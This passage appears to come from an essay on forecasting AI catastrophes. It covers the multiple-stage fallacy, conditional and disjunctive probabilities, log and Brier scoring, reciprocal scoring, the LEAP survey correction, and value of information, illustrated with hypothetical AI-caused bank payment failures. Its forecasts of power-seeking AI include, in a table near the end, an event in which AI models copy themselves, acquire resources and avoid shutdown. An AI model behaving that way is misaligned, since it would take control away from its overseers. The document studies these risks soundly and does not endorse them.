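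Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 going through the last two stages. A Trump who had already won a string of states would be a stronger candidate and harder for the party to reject. The rules of the contest also linked the stages. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points out that by January 2016 Trump had been in first place long enough for the nomination rules to favour him.

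An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner, who would pass each stage 95% of the time, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one, who would pass each stage 45% of the time. His chance of passing any single stage, considered on its own, would be 50%. But his chance of passing all six would be about 8%, rather than the 1.6% we get by multiplying 50% by itself six times, because he would usually be exceptional in the cases where he passed them all. After he had passed four stages, he would probably be exceptional, and his chance of passing the last two would be 68%.

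Yudkowsky also says that people are reluctant to give a stage a probability of 90% or 95% even when that is warranted, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence, and that they forget there may be other ways to reach the final outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account of the same argument, notes that Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place.

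Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way. Jeff Kaufman, one of the people he criticised, had multiplied many probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy. Another commenter objected that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and during the freezing. If it did, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which should raise nearly all the later probabilities too. The commenter thought few people could make that adjustment properly across some thirty steps.

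Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, the right response is to multiply the probabilities. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how much it requires. He thinks his own argument needs at least three separate steps: AI has to arrive, the safety problem has to be hard, and people have to fail to solve it.

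He tested his estimate by cutting the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because he was trying to keep the versions consistent. Soares quickly made up numbers for both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that the longer list had lowered his estimate.

Soares argued that an AI system able to do $1 trillion of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so few systems would do that much damage without also killing everyone. Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising the probability of his fifth premise for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his total.

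The bias can also make the risk look too high. Soares sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), making AI safe is fairly easy (75%) and researchers are competent and careful (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, gives the example of a forecaster who assumes that humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. The forecaster knows nothing about 2093, so gives survival that year a cautious-sounding 99%. If the forecaster gives every other year the same probability, the chance of doom comes to 63%.

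Harms was answering a reviewer who had multiplied five conditional probabilities to get a 2.6% chance of disaster from misaligned AI. The reviewer knew about the fallacy and said he had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms replied that saying so isn't enough, because the reviewer had also taken "the outside view on each step," and general uncertainty about the future can't tell us what to expect in a world where four safeguards have already failed.

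Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method goes too far. The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong total means that at least one of the numbers is wrong or that a route is missing, and a forecaster who never writes the numbers down can't find out which. Yudkowsky also relied on the stages to criticize Silver, because they let him compare 25% with the market's 75%. But his criticism does mean that a forecaster should describe the world in which each later stage would begin before giving that stage a number. In the payments example, a bank has been unable to stop an AI system for a whole day, its customers know, and the fault may exist at other banks.

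### Adding other routes

The three payments questions leave out the case in which an AI system shuts down a bank so large that losing that bank alone cuts off a tenth of a country. Suppose A, B and C all give a 2% chance of the outcome if the trigger happens and the failure doesn't spread.

| Forecaster | With spread | Without spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.8% | 20.8% |
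| B | 0.8% | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.4% | 2.2% |
| C | 2.5% | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1% | 2.6% |

The extra route adds little to A's total, but B considers it nearly twice as likely as the main one, because B expects a trigger and expects the other banks to contain it. With the extra route included, B's and C's totals are almost the same. The five-stage estimate that Harms criticised also left out a more likely route. Its author separately gave 8% to people deliberately misusing AI, about three times his figure for the route he had divided into stages.

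We can add the probabilities of these two routes because a failure can't both spread and not spread. Other routes overlap. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a criminal's AI system will halt a bank's payments and a 20% chance that the bank's own AI system will. Adding them gives 50%, but this counts twice the cases in which both happen. If the two are independent, there is a 6% chance that both happen, so the chance of at least one is 44%.

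A forecaster can avoid the problem by defining the second route as "a bank's own system does it and no criminal's system does," which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. Adding 30% and 14% gives 44% again. This method also works when the routes aren't independent, provided the forecaster estimates how likely the second is if the first doesn't happen.

A long list of routes to disaster can inflate the total probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* compares this error with Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 10% has committed to a 65% chance of disaster. If each route deserves 2%, the right answer is 18%. People find small probabilities as hard to take seriously as large ones, so the same reluctance to use extreme numbers that lowers the estimate for a chain of steps can raise the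 estimate for a list of routes.

### How splitting a question changes the answer

Psychologists have found that people's estimates depend on how a question is divided. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems." This group gave the seventh branch about 8% on average. Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%.

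A forecaster who adds a category for disasters that begin in some other way will probably make it too small for the same reason. The researchers also found that people thought a cause was more important when the diagram split it into two branches.

Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), explained such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has "support," the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is A's support divided by the total support for both. If A has a support of 2 and B has 6, people will give A a probability of 25%. Listing the ways A could happen might raise its support to 4 and its judged probability to 40%, while listing the ways B could happen might instead raise B's support to 10 and lower A's judged probability to 17%.

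In one experiment, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the category made the estimate more accurate in this case.

The same thing could happen with the payments questions. If a questioner lists shared software, stolen passwords and unpaid debts between banks before asking about spread, forecasters will probably give a higher number than if the list names backup systems, emergency loans and regulators who can cut a bank off. A fair questioner would provide both lists or neither.

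Adding steps can also raise an estimate if people judge the whole story at once. At a congress in Istanbul in 1982, psychologists asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that it and the United States would suspend relations. Rating the more detailed event as more likely is the conjunction fallacy, which Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate with a war over Taiwan. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story easier to believe.

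Adding stages can raise or lower a forecast, depending on how the forecaster uses them. Someone who reads a vivid account of a rogue AI system, a banking panic and a collapse will probably find it too likely. If the same reader has to estimate the probability of ten separate steps and won't go above 80% on any of them, the combined probability can't exceed 11%. Dividing a stage into alternative routes usually raises its estimated probability, but not always. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities people give to the parts of a question can add up to too little as well as too much.

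A forecaster can look for these effects by estimating the probability of the whole disaster directly, then comparing it with the product of the stage probabilities. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert considers a related development and estimates the event's probability with and without it. For example, if the development has a 20% chance, and the event has a 45% chance with it and 5% without it, the total is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 13%. The expert has to decide which number to change, and may notice something the first estimate left out.

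Good Judgment's superforecasters directly estimated a 1% chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises were true, five times the product of their median probabilities for the individual premises. Some of them may not have raised their probabilities for the later premises enough given the earlier ones, but taking medians can also cause such a gap by itself. Suppose three people give the two stages of a disaster probabilities of 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each stage is 10%, which gives a product of 1%, but two of the three people's own probabilities multiply to 9%. Anyone combining a group's forecasts should therefore multiply each person's probabilities before taking the median.

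### Deadlines

Each stage takes time, so a late trigger may not leave enough time for the later stages to happen within the forecast period. For example, a slow disaster's trigger might be certain to happen within a ten-year period and equally likely at any point in it. If half of all triggers eventually spread, and the spread takes four years, only triggers in the first six years leave enough time. The chance of spread within the ten years is therefore 30%, not 50%. If half of the cases that spread then harm society after four more years, only triggers in the first two years can lead to harm within the period. The chance of the whole disaster is then 25% eventually but only 5% within the ten years.

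Forecasters will overestimate the probability of a catastrophe by a given date if they multiply the probabilities that each stage eventually happens. The payments questions avoid this by counting their time limits from the first failure. The failure has 30 days to spread and the loss of access has 60 days to begin, whether the trigger comes in January 2027 or December 2028. However, the later questions may resolve after the trigger question's deadline.

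Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 1% probability to Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070. In a separate question, they gave 6% to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. They thought AGI was 40% likely to arrive by 2070, so the probability of both is 2.4%. The extra 130 years may explain much of the difference between 1% and 2.4%, although the two questions also describe the danger in different words.

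A trigger's date can change the later probabilities in other ways. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, because researchers would have had longer to make it safe. Banks might be better prepared for an AI failure in late 2028 than in early 2027. A forecaster who believes this should give a separate probability of spread for each year, then average them, weighting each by how likely the trigger is in that year.

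### "Given that it happens" and "if we made it happen"

The chain rule uses the probability of spread when the trigger happens by itself. That can be very different from the probability of spread when somebody causes the trigger on purpose. For example, a regulator could halt one bank's payments on a quiet Sunday, with staff standing by at every other bank, and find that nothing spread. The test would show something about the banks' procedures, but it wouldn't give the probability used in the chain rule, because a real failure is more likely when a system is already under strain or its defences are weak.

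People often mistake a conditional probability for a measure of cause and effect. Metaculus offers "conditional pairs," in which forecasters estimate the probability of an event twice, assuming first that another event happens and then that it doesn't. In one pair, they estimated how likely Google's parent company, Alphabet, was to lose value if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had at least 5% of the market in March 2024, and how likely if it didn't. Metaculus called such pairs a step towards understanding "the impact of particular events and policy decisions." But Bing might reach 5% because people were tiring of Google, which would hurt Alphabet whether or not they switched to Bing. If Microsoft instead reached 5% by paying people to use Bing, the forecast for Alphabet might not apply.

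The confusion is especially dangerous when the condition is a response to a disaster. Suppose 200 AI payment failures have begun to spread, half of them severe and half mild. Regulators can order every bank to switch off the AI system involved, which always halves the chance that a tenth of the country loses access to its money, from 80% to 40% in a severe case and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. They mostly give the order when a failure looks severe.

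| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Share that end in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators give the order | 80 cases, 32 disasters | 20 cases, 1 disaster | 33% |
| Regulators don't give the order | 20 cases, 16 disasters | 80 cases, 8 disasters | 24% |

If regulators gave the order every time, 22.5% of the cases would end in disaster, compared with 45% if they never gave it. A well-calibrated forecaster would still correctly say that disaster is more likely given an order than given no order, but a minister would be wrong to conclude from this that the orders were harmful. To work out the orders' effect, the minister needs to compare cases of similar severity.

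## Scoring each stage, including those that never resolve

Suppose that in 2027 an AI system halts one bank's payments for two days, and the failure never reaches another bank. Of the three forecasters, A gave the halt an 80% chance and its spread 50%, B gave 80% and 10%, and C gave 10% and 50%. We can compare their forecasts using the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. It suits a chain of stages because the stage scores add up to the score for the whole chain.

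Forecaster A gave a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to a halt that doesn't spread. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so A's score for the whole sequence, ln 0.4 = −0.92, equals the sum of A's scores for the two stages, ln 0.8 + ln 0.5. A forecaster who was certain of what happened would score zero, the highest possible score.

| Forecaster | The halt happens | The failure doesn't spread | Sum of the stages | Final outcome only |
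|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.22 | −0.69 | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| B | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.008 |
| C | −2.30 | −0.69 | −3.00 | −0.025 |

Some rows look slightly off because of rounding. The last column shows each forecaster's score if the only question were whether a tenth of a country lost access to its money. That didn't happen, and C had given a 97.5% chance that it wouldn't, so C looks almost as good as B and much better than A. But scoring each stage shows that C's total was low mainly because C didn't expect an AI system to halt a bank's payments, and one did.

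A can claim more foresight than C, because A gave the halt eight times the probability that C did, but not more than B, who also gave it 80% and was more confident that the other banks would contain it. A expected a worse outcome than the one that occurred. Under this method, forecasters earn credit only according to the probabilities they stated beforehand, whereas a scorecard might award half a point for a prediction that half came true.

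### Why the Brier score doesn't add up

The Brier score can also grade each stage, but the stage scores don't add up to the score for the whole chain. The ranking of two forecasters can therefore depend on how the question is divided. Suppose D gives the halt 50% and its spread 50%, while E gives the halt 30% and its spread 1%. The halt happens and doesn't spread. The squared errors for the two stages add up to 0.50 for D and 0.49 for E, so E scores slightly better.

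Suppose the same two people gave their forecasts all at once, as probabilities for three endings: no halt, a contained halt and a halt that spreads. D would give 50%, 25% and 25%, and E would give 70%, 29.7% and 0.3%. If the halt is contained, the squared errors for the three endings add up to 0.88 for D and 0.98 for E, so D now wins, even though neither person's beliefs have changed. With the log score, E wins by −1.21 to −1.39 whether the forecasts are scored in stages or all at once.

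In *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) require a scoring rule to give a forecast the same score whether the forecaster makes it in one go or in stages, "coarse first, then fine." They had in mind economic data such as incomes, which statisticians often sort into brackets. They also require the rule to be proper and the score to depend only on the probability given to what happened. They prove that only the log score, in whatever units, meets all three requirements.

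The Brier and log scores also treat small probabilities very differently. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the choice between them as a value judgement about whether 0.01 and 0.001 are nearly the same forecast. If the event happens, the Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.980 and 0.998, but the log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that under the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats, on average, any forecast more than twice the true probability. For example, if a disaster's true chance is 2%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 5%. Under the log score, zero is the worst possible forecast in this case, because the score is minus infinity if the disaster happens.

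That infinite penalty is also the log score's main drawback. While building a training app, Greenberg (2018, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*) worried that users would never recover from one terrible guess, or would become too timid after a few big losses. An organiser can cap the loss on each stage at 6.9 by accepting only probabilities between, say, 0.1% and 99.9%. These limits are less restrictive for a chain than for a single question, because someone who gives the minimum to each of three stages still gives the whole disaster a probability of one in a billion.

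### When the condition fails

If no AI system halts a bank's payments by the deadline, the questions about spread and outcome are void. A and B then score −1.61 each on the trigger, and C scores −0.11. A and B disagreed sharply about whether a failure would spread, but this doesn't affect their scores because no failure occurred to test it. If the organiser instead resolved the question about spread as "no," B would score 0.59 higher than A, even though the safeguards B trusted had not been tested.

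Conditional bets work in the same way. In Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday neither wins nor loses if Monday is dry. Hanson proposed a market in which anyone can bet by changing the current probability, and a scoring rule determines the payments. He proved that with the log rule, a bet on Tuesday's rain given Monday's doesn't change the market's probability of rain on Monday, and that with other rules it generally can. An expert on payment systems could therefore correct a market's estimate of how far a failure would spread without changing its estimate of whether an AI system will halt a bank's payments, which the expert may know very little about.

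Voiding a question keeps the scores fair but weakens the incentive to think hard about it. If a halt has a 10% chance of happening, there is only a 10% chance that forecasts about what follows it will be graded. An honest answer still gets the best score on average, but a careless one lowers the average only slightly. Organisers can partly offset this by paying for written reasoning about the later stages, whether or not the trigger happens.

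They should also compare two people only on questions that both answered. A log score can't be positive, so each extra question can only lower a person's total. Somebody who skipped the trigger question and forecast only the spread would avoid C's loss of 2.30 without showing any foresight about the trigger.

### Skill and luck

One contained halt is weak evidence that B understands banks better than A. B gave containment 90% and A gave it 50%, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally should favour B by 1.8 to one, or about 64%. If A was right and the failure had an even chance of spreading, B would still have scored better half the time. The onlooker would need to see six contained halts in a row to favour B by more than 20 to one. A single halt is stronger evidence against C, favouring A over C by eight to one, because their forecasts were so far apart.

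*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that identified the first superforecasters, says that telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes roughly 100 different questions. The project needed nine months to collect enough answers. A three-stage forecast gives at most three answers, and many will give only one because the trigger never happens.

Forecasters could get more resolved stages by writing similar chains for hospitals, power grids and airports. But if one faulty AI model caused failures in all three, those failures would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A few resolved stages can show that someone was wrong to call an event impossible, but they can't show that anyone is good at forecasting AI disasters.

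### Outcomes that nobody can score

If the stage scores are added together, an organiser can publish running totals. C would lose 2.30 as soon as a regulator confirmed the halt, perhaps years before an official estimate of how many people lost access to their money. Running totals help when an outcome is slow to resolve, but not when it resolves in 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead, or when the outcome is human extinction.

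A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if somebody will calculate the score whether or not the event happens, so it fails for human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2100. If people survive to calculate the score, an honest forecast of 10% would receive −0.11, while a forecast of 0% would receive a better score of zero. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming to see no risk. Betting money has the same flaw, since nobody could spend the winnings after extinction.

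If the last stage never resolves, one option is to score only the earlier stages and label the last one untested. Another is to grade forecasters on something they can learn now.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, organisers grade forecasters on how well they predict the answers of another skilled group. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good records into two teams that can't talk to each other. Each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast and earns a larger prize for getting closer. If each person expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

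A game that rewards forecasters for matching each other can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who alone changed their answer would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and that others who do it will reach the same number, only 500 million is a safe answer.

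The method can still go wrong in at least four ways. Forecasters might copy a bias they expect in the other team, ignore something they believe the other team doesn't know, be lazy, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues think large, anonymous teams would help with several of these problems. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

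In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 online participants forecast ten things for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and the price of oil. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, and another, the reciprocal group, for being close to a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group rewarded for truth, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used participants' full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the group rewarded for truth.

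This is good evidence that people try about as hard to predict experts as to predict events, but much weaker evidence about AI catastrophes. The questions were about events less than four weeks away, and the panel that participants had to predict was accurate on those questions, while a panel on human extinction might not be.

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for every question about years after 2030. The 169 participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried.

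| Median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Extinction again includes a population below 5,000. The results are weak evidence that better forecasters see less danger, because the best fifth of the experts was only five people, and superforecasters beat experts overall only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot. They may simply know each other's opinions. Nobody has shown that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about events decades away.

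Reciprocal scoring also can't reward a person for being right when the whole panel is wrong. If the panel thought like B, A would have to report B's numbers to win, even if A had found a real weakness in the banks. A panel of alarmed forecasters would put the same pressure on a sceptic. It is therefore essential that the tournament collects people's own forecasts separately.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends treating reciprocal scores warily, as a "silver standard." It proposes pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, and trusting the reciprocal scores only as far as they prove useful, for example by predicting events that people can check. For a chain of stages, an organiser could score forecasts of the trigger and propagation against events, and use reciprocal scoring only for the distant outcome. The organiser should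 report the two kinds of score separately, because adding them would mix skill at predicting events with skill at predicting a panel's forecasts.

### What the expert panel was asked

Readers, and even researchers, can easily confuse a forecast of opinion with a forecast of events, as happened in the first report of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute corrected after a dispute. The panel's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report described as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

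Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes isn't a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 80% or 90%, but it probably isn't 55%. A blogger called titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through the three questions that people had mixed up:

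- How likely is progress to be rapid?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The average share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is well above 23%. The best forecast of the share also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error it is the average, 36%, but under absolute error it is the median, which is 20% because the expert thinks progress probably won't be rapid.

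Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some of the experts were probably giving their own probability of rapid progress while others were predicting a vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who developed reciprocal scoring, argued that even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully report what other experts will say. The researchers also said that the error had little effect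 on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that one question out of 18 didn't discredit the rest.

The correction was right, but it makes the 23% much less useful for estimating how likely rapid progress is. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability first, then adding a scorable question about the panel. When a panel will decide the answer in a staged forecast, forecasters should likewise give one probability that AI will cause a societal collapse and another that the panel will say it did.

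### Warnings that prevent the harm

A prediction can also fail because people act on the warning. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 the programs would read "00" as 1900. Some commentators predicted failing power grids, empty shops and a recession. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem. In the end there were scattered faults but no disaster. In one of the more serious cases, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

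People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a catastrophe or wasted a lot of money. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already fixed.

Dividing the Y2K prediction into stages narrows the dispute. The trigger was that unrepaired programs would fail. Engineers could test this by setting a computer's clock forward, and many programs did fail such tests. Nobody ran a comparable test of whether the failures would have spread through supply chains, or whether society would have broken down. The programmers who warned of faulty software therefore have good evidence for their claim, but the people who predicted collapse don't. Neither the repairs nor the quiet New Year shows whether society would have collapsed if the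 programs had been left unrepaired.

Forecasters who work on catastrophes should want their warnings to help prevent them, even if that makes their forecasts wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that it would be "poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck." But a forecaster graded only on accuracy has a reason to keep quiet, because a high forecast will score worse if the warning works.

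Sometimes no single published probability can be accurate, because people act on it. Suppose a payment failure has a 60% chance if banks do nothing and a 20% chance if they repair their systems, which they will do only if the forecast is 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional probabilities.

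### Forecasting what happens if nobody acts

To write such a forecast, the forecaster has to say exactly what counts as acting. "Unless something is done" is useless, because somebody always does something. Here is a version of the payments question for the European Union:

> **If no new cut-off rule takes effect first, will an AI system halt or misdirect payments at an EU bank for at least 24 hours by the end of 2028?** This question uses the same event, dates, attribution clause and source as the original trigger question, but covers only banks licensed in the European Union. A new cut-off rule is an EU law or regulation, taking effect on or after 1 January 2027, that requires banks to be able to disconnect any AI system from their payments within one hour. Voluntary precautions, national rules and non-binding guidance do not count. If a new cut-off rule takes effect before a qualifying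 failure begins, this question is void.

This version treats individual banks' precautions as part of normal life. A forecaster who thinks those precautions will matter most should name them in the condition instead.

Any new rule would void the question, so asking it alone would make it too easy for an alarmed forecaster to avoid being scored. The forecaster should also give the probability that a rule takes effect first, and the probability of a later halt if it does. Suppose an alarmed forecaster gives the rule 60%, a halt without it 30% and a halt after it 5%. The overall chance of a halt is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. A sceptic also gives the rule 60% but puts a halt at 5% with or without it. If the rule takes effect and no halt follows, both score ln 0.6 + ln 0.95, or −0.56. This tie is fair because they disagreed only about what would happen without the rule, which was never tested.

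If no rule appears, the forecasters get a score for their 30% and 5%, but the result may be weak evidence of what the rule would have done, because the EU would be more likely to act if danger seemed close. To avoid this problem, Karger, Monrad and colleagues would ask what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately and what would happen if it didn't, with everything else the same at the start. Only one of those can happen, so they would grade the answers by reciprocal scoring.

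A forecaster who can explain any quiet year by saying the catastrophe was averted can never be proved wrong, even though that explanation is sometimes true. The forecaster should therefore state beforehand what evidence would support it. For the cut-off rule, the evidence might be that by the end of 2029 regulators have published at least three cases in which an AI system began to halt a bank's payments and staff used the new switch to stop it. Three such cases wouldn't show that any of the halts would have lasted a day, but they would show that the danger was real and that the rule was put to use. If there are fewer, the forecast for a world without the rule should be recorded as untested.

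The same standard should apply to sceptics. After a disaster, someone who had called it nearly impossible might say it happened only because regulators foolishly relaxed a rule. That excuse should count only if the original forecast named the rule and gave a separate, higher probability of disaster if regulators relaxed it.

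## What an early stage tells us about a later one

If an AI system halts a bank's payments in 2027, forecaster C learns much more from it than A does, because C didn't expect it. Anyone watching for early signs of an AI catastrophe should work out in advance how much each sign should change their beliefs. Value of information measures this for one person, but an onlooker choosing between two people's beliefs needs a likelihood ratio.

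### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues measure the value of a question by how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their log score on a later outcome. Suppose p is the forecaster's present probability of the outcome, and q is their probability once they know the answer to the earlier question. If q is right, moving from p to q improves the expected log score by

> D(q, p) = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

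Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the answer changes nothing, and it grows as q moves away from p. The forecaster doesn't know the answer yet, so the value of information is an average over both answers:

> Value of information = P(yes) × D(q if yes, p) + P(no) × D(q if no, p)

A gives a halt an 80% chance, and a halt would raise the probability of disaster from 20% to 25%, which gives D = 0.0074. A gives the absence of a halt a 20% chance, and it would lower the probability of disaster to zero if we leave out disasters that start in other ways, which gives D = 0.223. The value of information is 0.8 × 0.0074 + 0.2 × 0.223, or about 0.05. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the no-halt case, because A would be surprised not to see a halt.

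A value of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the value of learning the outcome itself, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and call the result the percentage of maximum. A's maximum is 0.50, so the trigger question scores 10%, meaning that its answer would on average remove a tenth of A's uncertainty about the disaster. The division also allows a fair comparison between people who are unsure and people who are nearly certain, since someone who gives a disaster a 0.1% chance has little uncertainty to remove.

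Here are the percentages of maximum for the three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Will an AI system halt a bank's payments? | Will it do so, and will the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% |
| B | 4% | 44% |
| C | 52% | 70% |

Forecaster B would learn little from a halt, because B expects one and trusts the other banks to contain it. All three forecasters would learn more from finding out whether a halt both happens and spreads. These figures describe only the forecasters' own beliefs, so if B is wrong about how banks work, B is probably also wrong about which questions are informative.

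### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave it. An observer multiplies the odds that the first forecaster is right rather than the second by this ratio. A and B both gave the halt an 80% chance, so their ratio is one and a halt can't help anyone choose between them, even though A thinks the whole disaster is 25 times as likely as B does.

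When something happens that both sides expected, people often present it as a victory for one of them. We can check for this using the forecasts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The 22 participants were in two groups, one much more concerned about AI than the other. The table treats each group's median as if it were one person's forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical | If it happens, it favours | If it doesn't, that favours |
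|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | Sceptics, 1.1 to 1 | Concerned, 1.2 to 1 |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | Sceptics, 2 to 1 | Concerned, 1.1 to 1 |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | Concerned, 8 to 1 | Sceptics, 4.5 to 1 |
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Concerned, 25 to 1 | Sceptics, 1.3 to 1 |

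The sceptics gave a breakthrough in mathematics twice the probability that the concerned group did, even though such a breakthrough might seem to support the concerned group's view.

The question about government testing has a large likelihood ratio but almost no value of information. A testing rule would be good evidence that the concerned group understood American politics better than the other group. But the median person in each group said it wouldn't change their probability of catastrophe at all. An onlooker who raised their probability because of the rule would be assuming that people who are right about regulation are also more likely to be right about extinction.

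### The search for informative questions

McCaslin and colleagues held 24 interviews about AI and human extinction, which led to 75 questions. Interviewees could win $1,000 for producing one of the best. Eight superforecasters then gave quick forecasts, and the team used these, along with colleagues' guesses at what worried experts would say, to choose a shorter list. The team asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction if the answer was yes, and from these the team could calculate the probability of extinction if the answer was no.

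The superforecasters rated thirteen of the team's questions and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the team's were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .10).

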